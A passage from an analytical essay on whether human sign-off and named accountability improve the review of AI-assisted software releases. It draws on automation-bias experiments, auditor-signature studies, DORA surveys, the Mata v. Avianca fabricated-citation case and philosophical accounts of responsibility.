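Machines handle most of the stages before the pharmacy's approver. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied a similar arrangement with 42 students, who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the rest received boards that had apparently been inspected and marked by a robot, though the researchers had made the marks themselves. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the pictures but left out five in the last quarter.

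Participants who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while participants working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time on the pictures and examined about as much of each one. Those who worked after the robot also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that they looked at the defects without properly attending to them, but the experiment was small and did not measure attention directly.

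The combined result still favours using both the robot and a person. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who accepted all its marks and found 3.3 of the remaining five would catch about 98%. People working alone found about 80%. The researchers chose the robot's accuracy, so the 98% isn't evidence about real inspection robots, but it shows that even an inattentive second check can add something to a reliable first one. The inattention matters for the defects the robot misses, because the person is there to catch them.

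### When two inspectors beat one

Sharing a task doesn't always make people try less. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants looked for a letter E hidden in noisy images, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. In the first of two experiments, neither member of a pair saw the other's results. Pairs found 71% of the letters, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent people with the lone inspectors' success rate would find about 65%, so sharing the task didn't reduce detection. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

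In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a highly reliable first inspector. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, second inspectors still found about three of the nine letters, roughly as many as people working alone, while pairs found about six.

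Task difficulty may explain much of the contrast with the chemical plant. Participants there could verify a diagnosis by opening two readings, so a second person had little to add. Lone inspectors missed most of the hidden letters, which left plenty for a second person to find. Code is probably more like the letters, because even a careful reader can miss a fault. A second reviewer could therefore be well worth having, especially if she forms her own view before seeing the first reviewer's results, unlike the pharmacy's approver, who sees the green ticks first.

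### Meta's trial with individual reviewers

These were all laboratory tasks, and most participants were students. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that Meta ran with its own engineers. Engineers at Meta can ask a whole team to review a proposed change without choosing an individual. The researchers suspected that each team member then expected somebody else to do it.

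In spring 2023, Meta randomly divided 12,500 authors into two groups. For one group, whenever an author chose only a team as reviewer, the system also assigned the review to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. That person filled the role of the volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma.

Changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for review or under review. One engineer worried that assigned reviews would take time away from other changes, but the researchers found no significant slowdown for changes that already had an individual reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

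Because the trial was large and randomised, assigning each review to one person very probably caused the faster reviews. But Rigby and colleagues did not report how many faults the reviewers caught, so the trial can't show whether the reviews were any better. They did track how long reviewers spent viewing each change, to see whether people were rushing, and found no significant difference (p = 0.37). That is only partly reassuring, since the people who worked after the robot spent as long looking as those who worked alone and still found fewer defects.

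The pharmacy's approver is already the only person assigned to her step, so Meta's remedy would change nothing for her. It might have helped earlier in the pipeline, where nobody was assigned to consider unusual customers.

### A separate question for each stage

A defender of layered checks could reply that these experiments mostly gave several people the same job, whereas a sensible pipeline has each stage check something different. The tests show whether the code matches the description, the evaluation shows whether it runs fast enough without crashing, and the approver decides whether to release it. A review of earlier experiments by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, cited in the robot study, gives this reply some support. It found that people make less effort when their contributions duplicate one another's. Someone who knows that nobody else will do her check has less reason to neglect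 it.

However, separate questions can leave each fault with only one chance of being found. Suppose faults come in three equally common kinds, and three specialists each catch 80% of one kind and none of the others. Together they miss 20% of faults, which is much better than the 51% missed by three checkers who rely on one another, but worse than the 12.5% missed by three independent generalists who all check for every kind. To do better than the generalists, each specialist would have to catch more than 87.5% of their own kind of fault.

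A more serious danger is a fault that no one's question covers. The four people who handled the reminder emails had separate questions, but the fault got through because none of the questions covered which customers the feature would miss. The managers who divided up the work need to compare the questions with the ways a release could hurt a patient, because the approver sees each release only after the other stages have finished.

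An approver who asks only whether the earlier stages passed adds nothing, because the pipeline could check that without her. She can add something by asking which kinds of customer no test included, because nobody else has asked that. She might be able to answer it in 12 minutes, provided her screen lists the customers the tests did include.

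## Whether a named signature improves release decisions

A company might put the approver's name on each release in the hope that she will then ask harder questions about it. Companies rarely spell out why this should work, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. The signer expects to answer for her decision.
2. That expectation makes her try harder.
3. Trying harder makes her more likely to detect a bad release.
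4. She can act on the doubts that her checking raises.
5. The signature has no side effect large enough to cancel the gain.

All five have to be true of the same person in the same job. If the approver tries harder but nothing she can check reveals the fault, the extra effort tires her without changing which releases go out. Much of the evidence supports only one part of this argument, and it comes mostly from studies of laboratory tasks, cockpits and accounting. Meta's reviewer trial came closest to a direct test in software, but it assigned reviews to individuals and measured speed, so it cannot show whether recording a name helps anyone find faults.

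### Whether signers expect to answer for a release

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat accountability as several separate questions: who must answer to whom, for what, by which standards and with what consequences. A name on a release record settles only who must answer. The pharmacy's approver signs 10,000 releases a year. If her manager has never asked her about any of them, she has good reason to think he never will. If he asks only about releases that led to complaints, she can expect questions only about failures that somebody noticed, which may be a small share of all failures.

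Research on airline pilots suggests that telling people they are accountable may add little. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong cue. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

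This could mean that accountability works only when people feel accountable. It could also mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable, since the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and had not assigned anyone to feel that way. A professional pilot already expects to answer for a crash, so an experimenter's instructions may have added very little. An experienced approver could likewise already expect to answer for a bad release, whether or not her name is on the form.

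A signature might still affect the signer directly, even if nobody ever questions her. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US public companies, was exploring a rule that would make the accountant in charge of an audit sign the report personally. According to *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), the board expected "the act of signing itself" to have important psychological effects.

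*Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) later seemed to fit this idea. It made the well-known claim that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. In its field experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top declared about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage can raise the premium.

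Later work has discredited the claim. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a group that included all five original authors, found no benefit from signing first in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct replication with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original paper.

The retraction removes a popular reason for believing in signatures, but it does not show that they are useless. The disputed claim was about where on a form people sign, while the pharmacy wants to know whether approvers make better decisions when their names are attached. The experiments also measured lying, and an approver who misses a fault usually hasn't lied, so making her more honest would not help her find it.

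### Whether accountability makes people try harder

Psychologists have studied accountability for decades, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that only highly specialised kinds of accountability lead people to think harder and more self-critically. These work best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their judgements and have a legitimate reason to ask.

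The audience's views matter because the easiest way to satisfy people is to tell them what they want to hear. Someone who doesn't know what that is has to prepare for objections from any direction. Timing matters because a person who has already decided tends to spend her effort defending the decision. Tetlock's general conclusion, in an interview with Julie Beck of the Atlantic, was that most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgement and choice.

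The pharmacy's approver meets few of these conditions. She knows her managers want releases to go out, because they send her 40 a day. She sees the green ticks before she starts to think about a release. Her name on the record may therefore encourage her to look for an acceptable reason to approve rather than to work out whether she should.

The study *Do the Right Thing* put staff from the account, research and creative departments of advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. If the approver answers mainly to a product manager with a deadline, the pharmacy should expect the same of her.

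The evidence on automation is more encouraging, though earlier experiments show that accountability has to overcome a strong tendency to rely on automated aids. In *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events but failed to announce six of them. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

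The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the wrong instructions. Although the aid made them worse at catching its mistakes, they still did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84.

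*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability helps people who use an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This is probably the best evidence that answering for a decision can reduce automation bias. The result doesn't apply to a company whose managers mostly ask the approver why a release is late, because she is then answering for delays rather than for her accuracy or overall performance.

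A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because each group was so small.

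Research on current AI advice is less settled. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to spot fake reviews with an AI system's help and put some of them under more financial pressure. The paper's first version reported that people used the advice better when more was at stake, and more often rejected it when it was wrong. The August 2025 revision reports more cautiously that pressure can improve or worsen people's use of advice, depending on the circumstances. The experiment is only indirect evidence about signatures, because losing a bonus differs from having to explain oneself.

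More direct evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial in which people forecast demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary whether participants are accountable for the tool's errors, a responsibility similar to the approver's. The trial is due to finish in December 2027.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

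A company that names an approver also has to decide whether she must justify how she made her decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A signature is compatible with either, but people usually look up the name after something has gone wrong, so it creates outcome accountability unless the company arranges otherwise.

Outcomes are a poor guide to how well the pharmacy's approver works, because about 98% of her releases would do no harm even if she never looked at the screen.

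Laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which process accountability made people search more thoroughly for information, estimate probabilities better and give up failing projects sooner. One explanation is that people held accountable for outcomes have to be right without being told how, and the added stress makes their thinking more rigid. People who expect to explain their methods can feel safe as long as those methods are defensible, so they concentrate on them.

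However, Patil and his co-authors doubt that these results transfer easily to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants who had to justify their process didn't know which process the researcher would approve of, and that uncertainty probably made them think carefully. At work the approved procedure is normally in a manual, and an employee can follow it without thinking. If the approver had to confirm on a checklist that the tests passed, she would have a perfect defence for the missing emails, because the tests did pass.

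The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process or outcome. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests interest in what they thought, while some under outcome accountability got only a bonus for being right. Patil and colleagues think this difference could explain part of the benefit of process accountability, and that even a change from "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" can affect how people respond.

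Outcome accountability also has advantages. Patil and his co-authors cite experiments by Langhe and others in which it impaired performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required judging a case as a whole. Tetlock and Mellers add that it can expose a procedure that has become an empty ritual. If the pharmacy's approver follows the checklist perfectly for a year and patients keep missing their medicine, someone should question the checklist. A year of outcomes may therefore be more useful for judging the procedure than for judging the person who followed it on a particular day.

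### Whether effort finds the fault

If a signature does make the approver try harder, the extra effort can help only with mistakes caused by too little effort. An accounting dissertation summarised in *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation* tested the distinction between such mistakes and others using two biases. One was recency, the habit of giving too much weight to the evidence that comes last. The other was the curse of knowledge, the inability to set aside what one knows when judging how a situation looked without that knowledge.

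In the experiments, accountability eliminated recency bias among the MBA students, while professional auditors didn't show the bias even without it. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group. The dissertation's explanation is that accountability can change how hard people think, but not what they know, what they remember or what information they have in front of them.

The students in Skitka's flying task could catch every mistake the faulty aid made by checking the instruments, which were on the same screen and always right. The approver has no such instrument, so looking more carefully at her screen won't show her which customers won't get an email.

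Unlike a participant in a laboratory study, though, she can look for more information by opening the code, creating a test customer with two prescriptions or telephoning the author. If having to sign led her to do this, she would know more, and the limit the dissertation describes would matter less.

To spend 40 minutes on each of the six most worrying releases, she would have to cut the other 34 to about seven minutes each. This is probably a better use of the day than spending 12 minutes on every release, provided she can tell in advance which six to worry about. The reminder emails would most likely have been among the 34.

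More effort can even make judgement worse, as Lerner and Tetlock warn in their review. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountable people became more susceptible to information with little bearing on the question, because they wanted to be thorough and gave weight to everything they had. A conscientious approver with a screen full of irrelevant measurements might do the same, and feel more confident as a result.

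### Whether the signer can act on a doubt

Approvers mostly find reasons to doubt a release and rarely find proof that something is wrong with it. An approver may suspect that the reminder emails will miss somebody, but her only evidence may be that every customer in the tests has one prescription. If the pipeline lets her only approve or reject the release, she must either ignore a reasonable doubt or block a feature that is probably fine.

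Auditors have an option between approving a company's accounts and rejecting them: they can issue a qualified report, which states their reservations publicly. An approver might similarly release a feature to a small group of customers for a month, or attach a condition that its author must meet. Without a middle option like this, having to sign may make her more anxious about doubtful releases but not change her decisions.

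### Naming auditors in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States

The best natural experiments on naming an individual come from auditing. An audit firm's report on a company's accounts traditionally carried only the firm's name, even though one senior accountant, the engagement partner, led the work. Several countries have since required the partner to sign the report or the firm to disclose the partner's name.

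Britain began requiring audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names in 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared companies' accounts before and after the change. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect signs. One was abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments larger than expected for a company's business, which sometimes indicate that managers have manipulated profits.

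In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which suggests that some partners were acting on their doubts. Profits became more informative to investors, but audits also became significantly more expensive. Carcello and Li found broadly the same improvement when they compared British companies with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

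The American rule produced a much weaker result, although at first sight it also seemed to work. From 31 January 2017 the PCAOB made firms disclose the partner's name for every audit of a public company. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that in the first year audit quality and fees rose significantly and audits finished sooner.

Cunningham and her co-authors saw similar improvements in several of their measures when they compared each company with itself a year earlier. They then compared the newly affected companies with two groups that the rule had not newly affected. Companies in one group had already disclosed their partner at the annual shareholder meeting, and those in the other had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect. If naming the partner had caused the improvement, the newly affected companies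 should have improved more than these groups.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies became relatively quicker to report bad news than good. Fees rose about 4% compared with companies that had disclosed early, but not significantly compared with the other group. The researchers calculated that the other eight effects were unlikely to exceed a third of a standard deviation, so a large improvement in auditing is unlikely but a modest one is possible. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies also found no significant market reaction to the disclosures.

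One possible reason for the difference between the two countries is that American partners don't sign anything in their own names. They sign the report with the firm's name, and the firm names the partner on a separate form, Form AP, up to 35 days after the report first appears in a regulatory filing. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member who had wanted personal signatures, called the form a compromise. Cunningham and colleagues accept that using the form instead of a personal signature removes any psychological effect of signing.

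American partners also already faced more litigation and closer supervision, and the large accounting firms argued that partners had a strong sense of accountability before the rule. If so, another reminder would have made little difference. Similarly, the pilots in the experiment performed no differently when the researchers made them formally accountable.

The difference could also come from the research methods. British auditors began signing their names just after the financial crisis, when they had many other reasons to be strict and companies' profits were unusual. Carcello and Li's comparison with foreign companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected auditors similarly everywhere. In the American data, the apparent improvement mostly disappeared once the researchers used comparison companies from the same country, which shows how easily a general trend can be mistaken for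 the effect of a name.

Dutch evidence makes it less convincing to credit the signature alone for better audits. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* examines the Netherlands, where partners had no tradition of signing reports in their own names until the law required it. The study found no substantial change in audit quality compared with earlier years or with Britain, which had not yet adopted personal signatures.

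Even if the British result is correct, it concerns people with far more control than the pharmacy's approver. An engagement partner leads a team, decides what it will examine, can ask for more evidence and knows the client. A signature might well make a partner use these powers more carefully, but the approver, who has 12 minutes and a summary, has few such powers.

### Release approvals in the DORA surveys

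DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, has surveyed people in the software industry about how their teams release software. Its founders, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), reported in *Accelerate* that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee released less often, took longer to deliver changes and were slower to restore service after a failure. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with such formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

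These results suggest that an extra approval doesn't necessarily make releases safer, but they are correlations in self-reported team data. A company may introduce an approval committee because it has just had several bad outages, and the committee would then look useless even if it prevented some failures. The link with low performance also comes partly from how DORA defines performance, because it counts slow delivery as poor performance and an approval takes time.

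The surveys didn't compare named approval with anonymous approval, either. An approver on an outside committee typically knows little about the code, whereas a named approver might be a colleague who works on it every day and can judge the release well. The senior sign-off rule that Amazon denies introducing could have resembled either arrangement, depending on whom the engineers had to ask.

DORA's 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, focused on AI. Greater use of AI was associated with faster software delivery and less stable releases. This supports the suspicion that reviewing code has not kept up with writing it, but the survey cannot show whether more signatures would have helped. DORA's research is most useful as evidence against the claim that outside approval obviously improves stability, since a large benefit should have shown up in the failure rates.

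### Lawyers who signed fabricated citations

Lawyers are a more direct example of what happens when people sign work that AI has written. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into it, and the court can punish them if they did not. The signer is named, knows that an opponent will read the filing, and risks their career. If a signature alone were enough to make people check AI-written work, we would expect lawyers to check their filings.

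In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York court decided in 2023, a lawyer signed a filing that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. The colleague could not sign it because he wasn't admitted to practise in that court. The filing cited at least six judicial decisions that did not exist. The signer later said he had read the document for flow and large grammatical errors but had not looked up any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

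This failure is harder to excuse than anything the pharmacy's approver did. The signer had full authority to withhold the document and could have detected the fault by searching a legal database, which takes a few minutes and gives a clear answer. Instead, he trusted a colleague he had known for many years. Sharing a task makes people check less in this way, even when only one of them signs.

Many more cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. If it has grown by even two a day since then, it would now have well over 1,000. Some of the material was filed by people representing themselves, who also have to sign their filings but don't risk a professional licence.

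The number of signed court filings with fabricated citations doesn't show whether signatures deter careless use of AI, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. If they had signed ten million, 1,000 with fabricated citations would be one in 10,000, and signing might look like an excellent safeguard, but if they had signed 100,000, the rate would be an alarming one in a hundred. A federal judge in Alabama made a similar argument about the penalties behind signatures in July 2025, writing that there would be fewer such cases if fines and public embarrassment worked, but that also can't be judged without the total.

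The growth in cases doesn't settle the question either. If the use of AI in filings grew tenfold while fabricated citations grew fivefold, the rate of fabricated citations per AI-assisted filing would have halved. The database also includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court discussed, so the number could rise just because opposing lawyers have learned to look for them.

Even an accurate rate would not show whether signatures deter people without knowing how often similar lawyers file fabrications when nobody's name is on the document. Courts require signatures, so that comparison group hardly exists. The cases do refute the stronger claim that a signature can be relied on to make someone check. More than 500 decisions are ample evidence that people will sign AI-written work without doing a check that takes minutes.

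### Defensive refusals

A signature can change an approver's decisions without making her better at recognising bad releases. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence she requires before raising an alarm. Accountability can change only the amount of evidence she requires. In their example, three equally skilled analysts judge whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. The analyst who most fears missing a case raises the alarm on weaker evidence, so she catches more real cases but also accuses more innocent countries.

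Suppose the pharmacy disciplines an approver over a harmful release, and her successor responds by refusing anything unfamiliar. The successor stops 30% of harmful releases instead of 10%, but she also refuses 10% of the harmless ones. In a year she stops 60 harmful releases, 40 more than before, and delays 980 harmless ones, or about 25 for every additional harmful release she stops.

25 delays may be justified for a feature that could make a patient miss her medicine, but plainly not for a change to a button's colour. Some of the delayed releases will also repair faults that are already harming people, so refusing is not always the cautious choice. A company that counts only harmful releases would see the approver as a great improvement and never notice the delays.

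Accounting firms raised a similar objection to naming partners, telling the PCAOB that partners who feared personal liability would carry out unnecessary procedures and consultations instead of relying on their professional judgement. The firms had an obvious interest in saying so, and the evidence on American audit fees is mixed. Fees rose significantly in Britain, which is consistent with the objection, but the higher fees could also have paid for better audits.

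### Paperwork in place of checking

An approver who expects questions about a release can either check it or produce a record that looks as if she did, which is often quicker. Tetlock and Mellers worry that process accountability can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, and that people waste effort on convincing their superiors that they are rigorous. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability.

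If the approver spends three of her 12 minutes per release writing a justification, she loses a quarter of her reviewing time, or two hours a day. The justification might be worth that time if writing it made her think about what could go wrong, but much less so if she pasted in the AI system's summary. A manager reading the record could have trouble telling which she had done.

Outcome accountability has a similar problem. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers manipulated the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them, which cost the company money but kept earnings growing. An approver whose bonus depended on her record could split a dangerous release into several small ones to improve her success rate, or blame a failure on the author of the change.

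### Concealed errors

Once an approver has signed a harmful release, reporting the fault means reporting herself. Researchers have found that accountability for outcomes can make people defend a failing decision and commit to it further, and a signature makes clear whose decision it was. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and didn't withdraw them when their opponents wrote that the cases couldn't be found. They later submitted purported texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge remarked that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean at the start.

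In software, admitting a mistake quickly can do more good than reviewing a release carefully. If the pharmacy's approver realises after ten days that the reminder feature skips some customers, she could call the author and get those customers their emails before they run out of medicine. If she fears for her job, she may wait to see whether anyone complains.

Suppose a named signature raises the number of harmful releases a pharmacy's approver stops from 20 to 30 a year. Suppose she also notices 40 others soon after they go out, and currently reports them all early enough to prevent half the harm. Those reports do as much good as stopping 20 releases. If fear of blame halves the number she reports, the pharmacy loses the equivalent of ten stopped releases, which cancels the gain from the signature. No study of release approvals measures how often people conceal errors for fear of blame, so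 the real balance could be better or worse. Some software companies try to protect early reporting by holding blameless reviews after failures, which look for causes without punishing individuals.

### When the five premises hold together

The signer has to know before she reviews a release that somebody well informed may ask how she checked it, however the release turns out. A manager could arrange this by choosing a few approvals at random each month and asking her what she looked for. She couldn't predict which releases he would choose, and he would have no reason to want a particular answer, so this would come close to the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found useful.

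A signature also helps only if a competent approver could find the fault with the time and tools she has. A lawyer can look up a citation, so requiring his signature is useful if it makes him do so. But if the approver's screen doesn't list which kinds of customer the tests included, she might only learn from her manager's questions how to justify her approval better.

The approver then needs a response that matches her level of doubt, such as a longer trial with fewer customers, and the company has to count the good releases she delays as well as the bad ones she stops. It must be safer for her to report a mistake than to hide it. An engagement partner, who leads an audit, may meet most of these conditions. That is perhaps why the most favourable evidence for signatures comes from auditing, though the evidence is not favourable in every country that tried them.

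The pharmacy's approver meets few of them. Even if signing made her 50% better at finding faults, she would catch 15% of harmful releases instead of 10%. She would stop ten more a year, but 170 would still go out under her name.

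## Whether signing makes a person responsible for what they could not assess

If a patient complains about one of those 170 releases, the approver has a simple defence:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had some control over it, and knew about it or could reasonably have known.
2. The approver had no control over the missing emails and could not have known about them.
3. So she is not responsible for them.

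The conclusion follows from the premises, and most philosophers accept something like the first premise. The second is harder to defend than it seems, because the approver could have clicked "Reject".

### Control over the signature

In one of the most influential accounts of the control condition, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if she could have acted differently. She has guidance control if she acts from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons, which means it must allow her to recognise good reasons for acting differently and at least sometimes lead her to follow them. They think responsibility requires only guidance control.

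The approver normally has both kinds of control over her signature. She would have refused the release if a test had failed, and her refusal would have kept the feature from patients. She loses control over the outcome only if the pipeline releases the version no matter what she clicks.

Fischer and Ravizza also discuss a man who sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to swim out. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. They hold him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, an approver who signs without reading is to blame for not reading, but not for missing a fault that even a careful reading would have missed.

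Her excuse for the missing emails therefore rests mainly on the knowledge condition. She could have stopped the release, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to.

### Culpable ignorance

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. In the 1980s the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the issue of a medical journal that explained it. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame only for neglecting his reading or also for the injury.

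Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that a person who acts in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance goes back to an earlier choice that he knew was wrong. If the doctor honestly thought his reading could wait, they would ask whether he was to blame for thinking so, and so on back through his earlier choices. This inquiry will often find no choice he knew was wrong, so on this view people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance. William FitzPatrick and others reply that the doctor is to blame if he could reasonably have been expected to know better, given his abilities and opportunities.

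FitzPatrick's standard seems better for a job that consists of looking for problems. Under Rosen's standard, an approver too careless to think of checking would have a better excuse than one who felt guilty about not checking.

The approver doesn't know that the reminder feature will miss some customers. But if she knows how the pharmacy's past releases have turned out, she knows that about 1.8% of those she approves do harm. She approves nearly 10,000 a year, so she can be practically certain that some will hurt somebody, even though she can't say which. Taking a known risk, as every driver does, isn't always wrong. But even if her ignorance of a particular fault clears her of blame for it, that doesn't show she was right to go on signing.

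### Four approvers and the same release

Suppose four approvers, at four different pharmacies, each sign the release that misses customers with two prescriptions.

Ruth's screen has a link to a list of the customers used in the tests. She could have opened it and seen within a minute that each had only one prescription. She had time to spare but didn't open it.

Sam's screen has no such list. He spends 12 minutes reading the summary and sincerely believes that this would reveal any serious fault.

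Nadia sees the same screen as Sam, but she realized months ago that she can't tell from it which customers a feature will miss. She signs because the feature looks useful.

Owen knows what Nadia knows and has told his manager. The manager replies that Owen can sign or make way for somebody who will.

The excusing argument fails for Ruth, because she could easily have known about the fault. She is to blame for signing without opening the list and, because opening it would have revealed the fault, for some of the harm. Rosen would ask whether she realised she ought to open it.

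Sam, Nadia and Owen could not have known about the fault, so none of them is to blame for it, but they may still be to blame for signing.

Sam signed in good faith. Whether he is to blame depends on whether it was reasonable for him to trust his own review. It was reasonable if he is new and his manager told him that 12 minutes was enough. But if he has spent two years approving releases that patients later complained about, he has had plenty of evidence that his reviews miss things, and he may be to blame for not realizing it.

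Nadia knew no more about the fault than Sam did, but she knew that her review was nearly worthless. If she signed a statement that the release was safe, she misled everyone who relied on it. Even if she vouched only for the test results, she let her managers count on a safeguard that she knew was missing. She is to blame because she let through a risk she couldn't judge and told no one, and she is equally to blame for the releases she signed the same way that happened not to harm patients.

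Although this seems to make it safer for an approver not to find out how little her reviews catch, Nadia would not escape blame by avoiding the question, because somebody who does so for fear of the answer has chosen her ignorance.

Owen has two excuses that Nadia lacks. He signed under threat, and his refusal would not have protected anyone, because his replacement would have signed. The threat is a strong excuse when he knows of no fault in the release and there probably isn't one. It would be much weaker if he knew that the release would deprive patients of their medicine. The second excuse is weaker in any case, since every possible replacement could use it too. Most of the blame for Owen's signature belongs to his manager, who knew that the review was worthless and demanded the signature anyway.

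### Accepting blame in advance

A signature might make an approver responsible in a different way, if she agreed to take responsibility regardless of what she could know. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) developed this idea for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagined a robot that chose its own goals and committed an atrocity. He argued that punishing the robot would be pointless because it can't suffer, and punishing its programmer or commander would be unfair because neither chose what it did. He concluded that armies should not use such robots.

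Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or general should accept blame, or praise, in advance for whatever an army's robots do. Under this "blank check" responsibility, she doesn't have to have caused a particular killing. She is responsible because she agreed to be, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' conduct when she takes command. In exchange, she gets the prestige of high office. They argue that the army should not use the robots if nobody will accept these terms.

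They acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating, since it blames a person who has no causal link to the act, but they think informed consent makes it fair. A person who is forced to accept is not liable, and whoever forced her arguably is.

On this view, Nadia may be the most responsible of the four approvers, because she signed freely and knew what she was missing. But she accepted blame only if she understood her signature to mean that, and a button labelled "Approve" is little evidence that she did. Sam's consent wasn't informed, because he thought he was vouching for something he had checked. Owen's manager forced him to sign, so the manager is to blame. Ruth is at fault whether or not she accepted blame.

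A serious objection is that blame requires fault. A commander who carelessly deploys a dangerous robot deserves blame even if she never agreed to accept it. If she took every precaution and had good reasons to deploy the robot, agreeing to accept blame can't make her blameworthy, just as a person can't become a liar by signing a form that calls him one. So accepting blame seems either unnecessary or ineffective.

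Champagne and Tonkens could answer that they want a fair target for punishment, and that victims are better off with some fair punishment than with none. They also expect a commander who will be punished for the robots' crimes to prevent them. This is a good reply for a general who can order more tests or keep the robots in storage. An approver who has only a summary and 12 minutes to decide has no comparable way to protect herself. Her signed acceptance of responsibility would satisfy people who want somebody to blame, but it would not make blaming her fair, and she would still be a moral crumple zone.

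The other objection is that an employee's consent is often weak. An approver who must accept blame to keep her job has less choice than a politician who seeks high office, and her salary probably doesn't compensate her for open-ended blame for 10,000 releases a year. People do accept unpleasant duties whenever they take a job, and ordinary economic pressure doesn't make every employment contract void, but her consent is weaker when she can't estimate what she is accepting or easily find other work.

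The rule about coercion would help Owen if he could prove the threat. Most managers won't put a threat in writing, and many approvers will understand it without being told. Champagne and Tonkens suggest a partial remedy, in which soldiers formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots and therefore do not accept a share of the responsibility. A pipeline could similarly let Owen sign under protest, with his manager's name recorded beside the instruction.

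Accepting blame also means little unless consequences follow. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody involved. Powerful people may find it easy to accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens because they are rarely punished. An approver has less protection, so her employer would probably find it easier to punish her.

### Answering without blame

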